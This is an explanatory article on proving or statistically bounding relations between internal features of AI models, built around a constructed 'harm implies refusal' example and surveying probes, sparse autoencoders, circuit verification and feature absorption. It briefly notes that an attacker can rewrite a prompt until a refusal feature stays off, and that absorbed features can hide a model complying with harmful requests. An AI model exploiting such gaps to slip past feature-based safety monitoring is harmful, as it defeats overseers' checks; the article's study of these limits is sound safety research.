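# Statistical and deductive guarantees about relations between internal features of AI models

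## Features, relations between them, and two kinds of guarantee

A guarantee about internal features is a claim, based on a mathematical proof or a random sample, that patterns inside an AI model occur together in a fixed way. The patterns are in the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Interpretability researchers study these numbers and can read some of them as concepts, such as "this request is harmful" or "the reply will be a refusal". A developer who can read both concepts may want to claim that whenever the model represents a request as harmful, it also represents a refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability, lists safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the purposes that most require looking inside a model.

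### Reading a feature from an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which has thousands of entries in current models. A single entry rarely corresponds to a single concept, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations instead. A feature is such a direction, or another readable pattern, that researchers take to represent a concept. Barez and colleagues also require that the pattern causally affect how the model expresses the concept, but the looser definition is enough for stating a relation between features.

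Take an invented activation of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 3), and suppose that the direction φ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) represents "harmful request". To read the feature, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results:

0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6

This number, the projection of h onto φ, measures how strongly the feature is present. The measurement is approximate and assumes that the model stores the concept along a straight line, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. Deciding whether the feature is active also requires a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the feature is active on this input.

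Researchers find directions mostly with two tools. One is the probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from activations. If the probe is linear, its weights give the direction. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it in later layers.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the few that remain. In the standard version, training penalises both the rebuilding error and the sum of the strengths. Someone must then name each dictionary entry by examining the inputs on which it is active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026)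 uses the more cautious word "latents" for these entries, because their match with the model's own features still needs to be established. Whether a feature's label is accurate is a separate question from whether two features occur together.

### Four kinds of relation

A relation is a claim that links two or more features, or a feature and the model's output.

The simplest relation is implication, where feature B is active whenever feature A is. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, require this of features extracted from image models. For example, "tennis" should be active on every input where "tennis racket" is active.

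An ordering compares the strengths of two features. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) wrote ordering rules for an image classifier in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. For instance, if the classifier outputs "truck", then "wheels" must be more strongly present in the image than "ears". Grandien and colleagues also want a general concept to be at least as strong, on average, as its special case when both are active. For example, a model may reasonably be more confident that a picture shows an egg than that it shows a chicken egg.

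Prediction goes further by using the strength of A to calculate a range for the strength of B. In an invented example, refusal strength lies within 0.5 of half the harm strength, so a harm strength of 3.6 predicts a refusal strength between 1.3 and 2.3.

Implication, ordering and prediction can all hold between two features because something else drives both. Causal dependence means that changing A changes B, or changes the output, and testing it requires intervening on the model while it runs. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did this in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found separate sets of SAE features for harm and for refusal, then multiplied the harm features by −3. The refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they altered randomly chosen features.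 These figures are averages over seven categories of harmful request, so they support a causal link but don't show that refusal follows harm on every prompt.

An average of this kind also depends on the changes the experimenter makes. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore writes a causal claim as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. For example, swapping each internal variable with probability 0.5 tests a different and much more demanding claim than swapping it with probability 0.1.

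### The running example

Consider the implication "when the harmful-request feature is active, the refusal feature is active". The example is constructed, and so are all its numbers. Let a(x) be the strength of the harmful-request feature A on a prompt x, and b(x) the strength of the refusal feature B. Both come from one fixed layer and one fixed token position, the last before the reply begins. The position is part of the definition, because a feature can be strong on one token and absent on the next; Yeo and colleagues measured refusal features on the special tokens that close a prompt, where those features peak. Let t_A and t_B be the thresholds. The relation is violated on x exactly when

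a(x) > t_A and b(x) ≤ t_B.

Suppose that the refusal direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and that both thresholds are 1.5. Four toy activations then give the following readings.

| Activation | Harm strength a(x) | Refusal strength b(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 3) | 3.6, active | 1.8, active | relation holds |
| (1, 4, −0.5) | 0.2, inactive | 2.0, active | relation holds |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.6, inactive | 0.6, inactive | relation holds |
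| (4, −1, 1) | 3.2, active | 0.2, inactive | violation |

An implication can fail only where its condition is met. A model that represents refusal on a harmless prompt, as may happen at (1, 4, −0.5), does not break the relation, even if the user finds this annoying. More seriously, (1, 1, 0) could come from a dangerous request that the harm feature missed, and that would not count as a violation either.

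The threshold for counting a feature as active can affect whether two features appear to be related. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined a feature that was active mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". When they counted any strength above zero as active, this feature was on whenever a second feature, for political words such as "Republican", was on. The overlap consisted of weak, spurious activations of the time feature, which a higher threshold could have excluded.

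### A claim about every input and a claim about a rate

The deductive guarantee is that, for all x in S, if a(x) > t_A then b(x) > t_B. S is the input scope, the set of inputs or activations that the proof covers. Mangal and colleagues define satisfaction of a rule this way and allow the scope to be every possible input, a region of inputs, or a set of test images. For a finite test set, one can check each image, but the result implies nothing about other images. A proof over a region also rules out unseen violations there, without assuming anything about how often different inputs occur. A single counterexample inside S refutes the guarantee.

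A designer can sometimes build the relation in. Cao and colleagues constructed an SAE that sets a specialised feature to zero whenever its assigned general feature is zero, so for every input, the specialised feature is active only if the general one is. This relation holds because of the SAE's construction, and it would still hold if the two concepts were related quite differently in the underlying language model. Other methods are needed to prove relations that nobody built in.

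The statistical form gives up "for all". It needs a distribution D over inputs, for example the prompts that users sent to a service last month. The violation rate is the probability that an input drawn from D violates the relation:

v = P(a(x) > t_A and b(x) ≤ t_B), with x drawn from D.

The claim is then that, with confidence 1−δ, the violation rate under D is at most ε. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) state a bound of the same form on a language model's average prediction error, which holds with probability at least 1−δ over the random draw of N held-out samples.

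The tolerance ε is the largest violation rate claimed for the inputs the model will receive. If ε is 0.001 and a service handles a million prompts a day from D, the claim allows an average of 1,000 violations a day. The number δ limits how often the procedure makes a false claim because an unlucky sample contains too few violations. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.002 and 100 teams each draw their own sample and run the same procedure with δ = 0.05. On average, at most five of them will wrongly report a rate of 0.001 or less. Lowering δ to 0.0001 makes such errors rarer, but the claim still allows an average of 1,000 violations a day.

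None of ε, δ and 1−δ is the probability that the model is safe. Even 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that this model meets the tolerance, because that chance also depends on how common such models were to begin with. Suppose only ten of a thousand candidate models meet the tolerance. With δ = 0.05, up to about 50 of the other 990 could pass by luck, along with at most ten that do meet it, so more than four fifths of the passing models could miss the tolerance. A model that meets the tolerance may still be unsafe, because the tolerance only concerns two features. The refusal feature may be active while the model goes on to comply, the harm feature may miss harmful requests altogether, and the prompts met in use may not resemble D.

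### Violations among all inputs and among inputs where A is active

The violation rate v has a second weakness, which comes from counting all inputs. It is a product:

v = P(A active) × P(B inactive, given A active).

The second factor is the conditional violation rate, which can be very high even when the overall violation rate v is tiny. Suppose the harmful-request feature is active on 100 of every million prompts, and the refusal feature is inactive on 40 of those. Then v is 40 in a million, or 0.004%, but the relation fails on 40% of the prompts where the harmful-request feature is active.

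The overall rate in this example cannot exceed 0.01%, even if the refusal feature is never active. A certificate that v is at most 0.1% would therefore be valid but vacuous, because it would add nothing to the knowledge that A is rare. Dividing an overall bound by the frequency of A gives a bound on the conditional rate. To show that the relation fails on at most 10% of the prompts where A is active, the developer would need an overall bound of 1 in 100,000.

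Studies of SAE features generally measure implication conditionally for this reason. Grandien and colleagues take the inputs where the special feature is active and measure the share where the general feature is active too. Cao and colleagues describe the same fraction as the usual test in language models. The overall rate is still useful for estimating the number of violations in a stream of traffic, but when harm is rare, it gives almost no evidence that harm and refusal are linked.

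Even a conditional violation rate can be low when two features are unrelated. If the refusal feature were active on 99% of all prompts, including harmless ones, the rate would be 1% with no link between the features. Cao and colleagues found a milder real case, a feature that was active on 20% of test tokens and had no meaning they could identify. Most of the interpretable, less frequent features were never active without it. By chance, it would have been active on only about a fifth of the tokens where they were active, so the pattern was not a coincidence, but it was hardly a relation between two concepts. A conditional rate is best read alongside how often B is active overall.

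Estimating the conditional rate takes a lot of data, because only prompts with A active can be used, and a million random prompts contain about 100 of them. A developer can deliberately collect harmful prompts, but the guarantee then covers only the distribution those prompts came from, and user traffic may contain other kinds of harmful requests.

### Independent and exchangeable samples

The usual statistical bounds assume that each example is drawn independently from the same distribution D. A thousand paraphrases of ten requests are not independent, because if the relation fails on one paraphrase, it probably also fails on other paraphrases of the same request. Neighbouring tokens in a conversation are not independent either. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal handle this by cutting text into contiguous sequences and drawing whole sequences uniformly at random from the dataset. This makes the draws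 independent, but D is now the dataset, not language at large.

The developer must also choose the features, thresholds and sample size before looking at the results. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal choose SAE features on one stream of data and evaluate on another. As Asiaee points out, an ordinary bound is also invalid if the developer checks the running total and stops when it looks favourable, which requires a bound designed for repeated checks.

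Some methods, including conformal prediction, need only a weaker assumption, called exchangeability. Data points are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but dependent draws can be too. For example, when prompts are drawn at random without replacement from a pool of 1,000 logged prompts containing ten violations, each draw has a 1% chance of being a violation. If the first draw is a violation, the chance for the second falls to 9 in 999. The draws are therefore dependent, but they are still exchangeable because every order of the same prompts is equally likely.

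Exchangeability gives a guarantee about the rank of a new example's score. Suppose a developer scores 99 calibration examples, held out to set a threshold, and one new example. If the hundred examples are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new one has the highest score with probability exactly 1 in 100, whatever the distribution. The argument fails if the new example differs systematically from the calibration examples, as it does when an attacker rewrites a prompt until the refusal feature stays off.

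## What a proof about internal features establishes

The input scope determines whether a deductive guarantee is possible. In the running example, the implication is false if the scope is every list of three numbers, because the toy activation (4, −1, 1) violates it. More generally, if two features are read at the same layer along directions that are not multiples of each other, some activation puts the first feature above its threshold and leaves the second below its own. A proof therefore needs a smaller scope, such as the activations that the model can produce, or a region around one of them.

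Over a small region, the proof can be very short. At the activation (2, −1, 3), the refusal strength is 0.3 above its threshold. If each entry can vary by up to r, and the refusal direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the strength can fall by at most r × (0.6 + 0.8) = 1.4r. The feature therefore stays active as long as r is less than 0.3/1.4, or about 0.21. This proof covers infinitely many activations, but they all lie in a cube with sides about 0.43 long. The published proofs use more elaborate versions of this calculation, and the hard part is nearly always connecting the region to inputs of practical interest.

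### A language for concept rules and a search for exceptions

Mangal and colleagues made an early attempt to prove relations between human concepts in a network. Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic statements: that one concept is stronger than another in an image, and that the classifier predicts a given class. Users combine these with "not", "and" and "or". To write that an image contains metal, for instance, they require "metallic" to be stronger than every concept on a list of irrelevant ones. They write the rule about trucks as "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears".

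The strengths come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For each concept, Mangal and colleagues got a direction by averaging CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the image's vector.

They wanted to check a different model, the classifier ResNet18, whose activations are not in CLIP's space. They therefore trained an affine map, z = Mw + k, to turn a ResNet18 activation w into an approximate CLIP vector z. Both the concept strengths and the predicted class can then be calculated from w alone, so the proof only has to cover the classifier's head, which turns w into class scores, and not the many layers that turn pixels into w. In this ResNet18, the head is a single linear layer from 512 numbers to ten scores.

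To check the truck rule, a solver looks for an activation w that meets three conditions:

- every entry of w lies between a stated minimum and maximum, which together form a box;
- the score for "truck" is at least as high as every other score;
- "ears" is stronger than "wheels" in z = Mw + k, by as large a margin as possible.

Calculating a cosine involves dividing by the length of z, which is not a linear operation. But this length divides both sides of the comparison, so it cancels and leaves a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. If the solver shows that no such w exists, the rule holds throughout the box. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample, and the margin measures how badly the rule fails. Each check took at most a few seconds.

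The box can contain activations that no image produced, and these can make the proof fail. Suppose activations have only two entries, the strength of "wheels" and the strength of "ears", and three truck images have the activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). "Wheels" is stronger than "ears" in all three. The smallest box around them allows any first entry from 1 to 3 and any second entry from 0 to 2, so it also contains (1, 2), where "ears" is stronger. If the head labels that point "truck", the proof fails, even though none of the images produced it. A box with 512 dimensions has 2^512 corners, and Mangal and colleagues had 21,000 training images, so almost none of the corners could match an image.

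### Which rules held

The images came from RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes. Annotators had marked the photographs for 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one produced 72 rules for trucks and 522 in total. They attempted proofs only for rules that held on more than 95% of the training images.

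That filter is too weak for a claim about every input. A rule that holds on 96% of truck images has exceptions, so it cannot be proved over any box that contains one.

They drew the box in three ways. The widest box ran from the minimum to the maximum of each entry over all images that ResNet18 assigned to the class. The second used only the correctly classified images. For the third, they split each class into groups of images that activated neurons in a similar pattern and drew a separate box around each group, giving 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

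The worst violation of every truck and car rule was smaller in the second version than in the first, and the group boxes reduced violations further. Each group box satisfied a different set of rules. Among the truck rules, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation in the wide boxes, while "wheels > coloured eyes" failed by a large margin. Two truck boxes and one car box satisfied every rule, but only because each had shrunk to a single point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

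They also tested CLIP itself as a classifier, with boxes centred on each class's average activation. The solver found a counterexample to every rule, even when the boxes extended only a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. Widening them to two standard deviations raised the worst violation from about 0.3 to about 6.

These counterexamples may reflect faults in the models, or they may be points that no photograph would produce. Mangal and colleagues often favor the second explanation. They would like to limit the scope to activations that come from realistic images, but they call describing such inputs mathematically an unsolved challenge, so they use a box as a stand-in for that set.

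The concept strengths are less reliable than the solver. Mangal and colleagues checked them statistically, by measuring how often the expected rules held on test images. The affine map reproduced CLIP's vectors only approximately, accounting for about 79% of their variation. In one case, ResNet18 mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane, but the vector mapped from ResNet18's activation was still classified as a ship. The proof is therefore exact about directions and boxes, but the claim that a direction means "wheels" rests on samples and can be wrong in ways that no solver would detect.

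### Proving that part of a network can stand in for the whole

Another kind of relation links the output to a circuit, a group of internal components that appears to be responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers usually hold all other components at fixed values, a step called patching, and compare the circuit's output with the full model's on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sample with a proof over a continuous region of inputs.

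The method joins the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. It calculates how far each layer's values can range, given the range of the inputs, and splits the problem into smaller cases when these ranges are too wide to show whether the outputs stay within the tolerance. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier proves that the outputs still agree within the tolerance.

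Every circuit found this way satisfies the guarantee by construction, so the rate at which circuits chosen from samples failed the same test is more informative. The test required each circuit to match the model on small changes to three images of one class or, for TaxiNet, to three runway images.

| Task | Components in the network | Sample-based circuits that passed | Average time to find a proved circuit |
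|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sample-based search took less than half a second in each case and produced circuits that were only slightly smaller. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 16.5 filters, compared with 19.2 for the circuits found with proof. So agreement on samples was poor evidence of agreement on nearby inputs, even in tiny networks.

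Fixing the components outside a circuit at zero or at their average is arbitrary, and the circuit may match the model only because of that choice. A second guarantee from Hadad and colleagues, robust patching, requires the circuit to match the model for all values that those components could take on inputs in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with fixed values passed this test. Finding a circuit that provably passed took about 90 minutes on CIFAR-10.

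The third guarantee is minimality, which removing parts one at a time does not always establish. Suppose that a network outputs x₂, and that a proposed circuit combines three parts, x₂, x₁ and x₁, by exclusive-or, so that the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that still works. Hadad and colleagues prove that one-by-one removal avoids this problem if adding components can never break a working circuit. Requiring both of the other guarantees ensures this property, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that the model could also reach any mixture of the activations it reaches there. The result may still not be the smallest working circuit in the network, and finding that one takes a slower search.

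Wider regions make the proved circuits less useful as explanations. On MNIST, a radius of 0.01 around each image gave circuits with about 16 neurons. At a radius of 0.05, the circuits needed nearly 29 neurons to reproduce the network's behaviour. That is most of the network, so these circuits explain little about it.

### Compact proofs and structureless noise

A proof can also bound how often a model is right, without requiring it to be right on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers ("Max-of-K").

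If there are 64 possible numbers and K is 4, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. A computer can run the model on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy. But each extra number in the input multiplies the count by 64, so this kind of proof soon becomes too long to compute.

Understanding the model allows a shorter proof. Suppose that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies whatever it attended to. A proof can bound the error in each step and combine the bounds, without running the model on every sequence. However, each bound assumes the worst case for its step. If those worst cases never occur together, the proved accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

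*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of the model, and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof. A mistaken explanation makes the bound weak but not false, which is useful when researchers disagree about what a model is doing. The same approach could in principle bound a violation rate. That bound would have no δ, because it would not use a random sample, but it would still need a precisely defined input distribution.

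The main obstacle is structureless noise. After an explanation has accounted for the patterns in the weights, small values remain that follow no pattern anyone can describe. With 10,000 leftover terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01, the sum is typically around 1 in magnitude if the signs are random. A proof that doesn't examine the terms must allow for a sum as large as 100, and examining them all makes the proof long again. Heuristic explanations treat the leftovers as random, which gives a more realistic answer, but an estimate instead of a proof.

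Noise becomes worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate compact proofs, because writing one by hand for each model and task had been the main bottleneck. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE in which a single list of features rebuilds the activations at many layers. The error bound at layer l has the form

e(l) ≤ K(l) × e(l−1) + t(l),

where K(l) is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two activations, and t(l) is the error in predicting this layer's activation from the features at the previous one. With an invented stretch factor of 2, an error of 0.01 grows to about 41 after twelve layers, even if no layer adds any error of its own.

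With current crosscoders, the resulting bound is vacuous for a full model, though not within a single MLP layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately). Part of t(l) arises because several features act on the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. An extra training penalty raised this to 60% while barely reducing reconstruction accuracy. This makes the features easier to reason about, but the bound for the whole model remained vacuous.

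### Proofs in language models by late 2026

Three studies from 2026 reached pretrained or GPT-2-scale language models, and each had to give something up.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components through which one token draws information from others. They tried to prove that a head's most-attended token stays the same when every entry in the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens, changes by up to r. They tested two heads in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) that earlier researchers had said play the same role, attending to an earlier copy of a repeated name. With r = 0.0005, the proof succeeded on all 60 test prompts for one head and on only one prompt for the other. Inspecting prompts individually would not have shown this difference as clearly.

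However, the regions are very small. Under Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so the region contains no other prompt. At 0.002, the proof failed for both heads on every prompt.

Only the results for the first layer are strictly proofs. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimated an error term from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor. They then searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of prompt and radius, and found none. The deeper results therefore depend partly on evidence that is good but not deductive. The method was also slow and loose in a larger model, GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. In that model's second layer, it certified 41% of cases, although the search found no counterexample in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

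Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closer to proving relations between features. They took a sentence, replaced words with synonyms or rephrased it, and drew a box around the resulting activations. They then calculated the lowest and highest possible strength of every SAE feature inside the box, much as in the cube example above. A feature among the 20 strongest is certain to stay there if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible strength.

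At layer 6 of GPT-2, only two or three of the 20 passed. Loose bounds explain only part of this. When Ladner and Althoff searched for the worst activation inside the boxes for a single synonym swap, the overlap between the old and new top-20 lists fell to 0.27 at the worst layer, where 1 means identical lists. The model itself is also fragile, since 21% of these small paraphrases changed its next-token prediction. This is discouraging for the running example, because if we cannot show that a refusal feature stays active under a synonym swap, we are unlikely to be able to show that it follows harm across all phrasings of a request.

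They also proved limits on how far an SAE's reconstruction can be from the real activation, for models up to Gemma 2 2B (2.6 billion parameters), but only one layer at a time. Joining the layers into one proof requires every activation that can leave one box to fall inside the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small for this.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changed the model instead. He removed the normalisation steps, which are awkward for solvers, from a GPT-2-scale network and replaced selected attention heads with short symbolic programs. The resulting three-connection circuit chooses a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. Somani proved that, on 1,280 listed prompts, the circuit always makes the same choice as a reference program, irrelevant changes to the prompt don't affect the choice, and each connection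 is needed for some prompts. He also proved that the choice stays the same if each entry of the final activation changes by up to 0.01. The whole check took 67 seconds.

For the first of these properties, the proof adds little to exhaustive testing, because every prompt on a finite list can be run. It adds more for the last property, which concerns infinitely many activations. The proof covers only the rebuilt model, not the original, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list. The approach was also sensitive to the task. Closing brackets seems to need the same algorithm, but an exact circuit for it required all 144 attention heads.

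The largest model covered by these results appears to be Gemma 2 2B, with a separate bound for each layer on how well an SAE reconstructs the activation. Somani's four properties are the richest set proved at GPT-2 scale, and they concern quotation marks in a modified model. None of these studies proves an implication between two concepts, such as harm and refusal, over the range of prompts that users write.

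### Whether proofs will scale

One reason for optimism is that AI systems can help write the proofs. Ladner and Althoff used generative AI to formalise theirs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A checked proof does not require trust in its author, so AI systems can write any number of them without lowering the standard. If the main obstacle to compact proofs was the labour of fitting one to each model, cheap AI labour removes much of that obstacle. AI systems may also find structure in weights that researchers have missed, which would leave less noise to bound.

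Developers can also make it easier to prove things about models. Somani removed normalisation from a model, which increased its loss by only 0.0087. Ladner and Althoff retrained an SAE taking the verifier's bounds into account and cut the proved error by about 90%, though the number of features that provably stayed in the top 20 barely increased. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve, and verifiers have been improving quickly.

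But no author, human or AI, can prove a false statement. CLIP broke every rule in every box that Mangal and colleagues tried, so better proof-writing would not have helped. Even when a statement is true, it may not have a proof short enough to be useful. Exact verification is NP-hard even for networks made only of linear pieces, so the running times of all known methods become impractically long in the worst case. The evidence on noise and depth suggests that large models trained without regard to proof will often be hard to verify.

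Defining the scope of the proof is the hardest part to automate. To prove that refusal follows harm, someone must define the set of harmful prompts precisely enough for a solver to use. A list of prompts will miss some paraphrases, and a box in activation space may include points that no prompt produces while missing prompts that matter. An AI system could propose a definition, but Lean cannot check whether it captures what people mean by "harmful".

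Proofs therefore seem likely to scale first for components that developers design to be provable, and for narrow regions that a system can recognise while it runs. A box of activations is one such region, because a deployed model can test whether each new activation lies inside it and treat any outside as unproved. Mangal and colleagues similarly suggest checking their rules at run time. The developer then has to estimate by sampling how much of the traffic would fall inside the box.

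## Whether a feature means what its label says

Proofs and statistical bounds concern the readings of features, but the developer in the running example wants a claim about the concepts of harm and refusal. No step of a proof or a sampling procedure uses the features' names. If someone accidentally swapped the names of the two features, every guarantee would still be valid, but its plain-English summary would be wrong.

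### From readings to concepts

Suppose that concept A is present in an input and concept B is absent. There are three possibilities:

- reading A is off, so the feature missed concept A;
- reading A is on and reading B is off, so the input violates the relation between readings;
- both readings are on, so feature B is active although concept B is absent.

The rate at which the concepts violate the relation is therefore at most the sum of three rates:

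P(A present, B absent) ≤ P(A on, B off) + P(A present, A off) + P(B absent, B on).

Suppose the readings violate the relation on 0.1% of inputs, feature A misses its concept on 2%, and feature B is wrongly active on 1%. The bound is then 3.1%, and nearly all of it comes from label error. A proof that the readings never violate the relation would only lower the bound to 3%.

The bound doesn't include the other two label errors, which are A activating when its concept is absent and B failing to activate when its concept is present. These errors can make a true relation look false, but they can't hide a violation. A developer can so reduce the label terms by lowering the threshold for A and raising the one for B, but this also produces more violations between readings.

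The bound assumes the worst case, in which every label error falls on an input where the concepts violate the relation. If the harm feature missed harmful requests at random and the model still refused 99% of them, only 1% of the misses would violate the relation. But unusual phrasing may cause both the feature and whatever triggers refusal to miss a harmful request, so assuming the errors are unrelated would be risky. As with the violation rate, when harmful prompts are rare, the developer needs to measure all three rates among those prompts, not over all traffic.

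Measuring label error requires a definition of when a concept is present. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs. The label error is then the share of inputs that belong to the concept or activate the feature, but not both. This works for "the prompt is harmful", which people can judge, but is much harder to apply to "the model represents the prompt as harmful", because nobody has a set of known correct answers about what a model represents.

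Even simple labels can be quite inaccurate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for first-letter concepts, such as "starts with b", in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the narrowest feature that was active on at least 70% of that letter's examples. Only 5% of these features approximately matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing this feature had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect. So a label's error on one set of inputs may be much lower than its error on another.

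### Feature absorption

Some label errors follow from how SAEs are trained. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. The feature did not activate on "short", but a different feature, for variants of "short", did.

The model still had the information because the "short" feature pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction. It was about five times as strong as the general feature typically was, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Deleting it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component before deleting the feature, the deletion had no significant effect. They call it feature absorption when a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover.

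The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the activation for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE can rebuild that activation with two features of strength 1, for a total strength of 2, or with one merged feature that points halfway between them and has a strength of √2, about 1.41. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the merged feature incurs a smaller penalty. In a toy experiment with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only alongside another, more general one, the SAE's general feature switched off whenever the specific one was on.

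An implication that holds between two concepts fails between their features when absorption turns off the feature in the conclusion. For example, every occurrence of "short" starts with S, and the model can spell the word, yet the "short" feature is on while the "starts with S" feature is off. Similarly, a refusal feature could be off because a narrower feature, such as "declining to give medical advice", had absorbed it.

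When absorption affects the feature in the condition, it can hide a false implication. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts ask for phishing emails, and a phishing feature has absorbed the harm feature on all 50. The model complies with those 50 and refuses the rest. The harm feature is on only for the other 950 prompts, and the refusal feature is on for all of them. The readings therefore contain no violations of "harm implies refusal", although the model complies with 5% of the harmful prompts.

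Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature dominates. Manual inspection showed that this measure misses partial absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, adds methods for detecting it.

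Two features' activations can also be related when the concepts in their labels are not. For example, one feature for political words was active only when the "time" feature was. To screen out such pairs, Cao and colleagues train a probe to detect when the more specific feature is active, and use the probe's direction as an estimate of the true concept. Both features must point in a similar direction to the probe, and the political feature did not.

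Absorption may not always involve a tidy hierarchy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined 58,104 pairs of concepts in which one strictly contains the other, such as words starting with "s" and words starting with "st". The corresponding features kept that strict nesting in only 0.8% of pairs. In 39%, both concepts mapped to the same feature, so the implication held trivially. Allowing more features to be active at once raised the probability that the general feature was active, given that the specific one was, from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. By the last stage, however, the general feature had become broad enough to cover unrelated concepts, so a high rate of agreement can be a sign of a worse label.

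### Tests on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in neural networks. In one demonstration, a probe used the activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive, even though the model's weights had been replaced with random numbers.

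Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. The probe's label may describe the review accurately even though the network never learned anything about sentiment. High probe accuracy therefore cannot establish what training taught a model.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on explicit alternatives, such as copies of the network with random weights, and compare the scores:

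p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies).

If three of 100 random copies match the real model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to BERT, every trained layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and the test measures only what the trained layers add.

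A developer could test the running example by training harm and refusal probes on randomised copies of the model and checking how often the implication holds. If it holds as often as in the original model, the wording of the prompts may explain the pattern. Randomising only some layers would instead test what those layers contribute.

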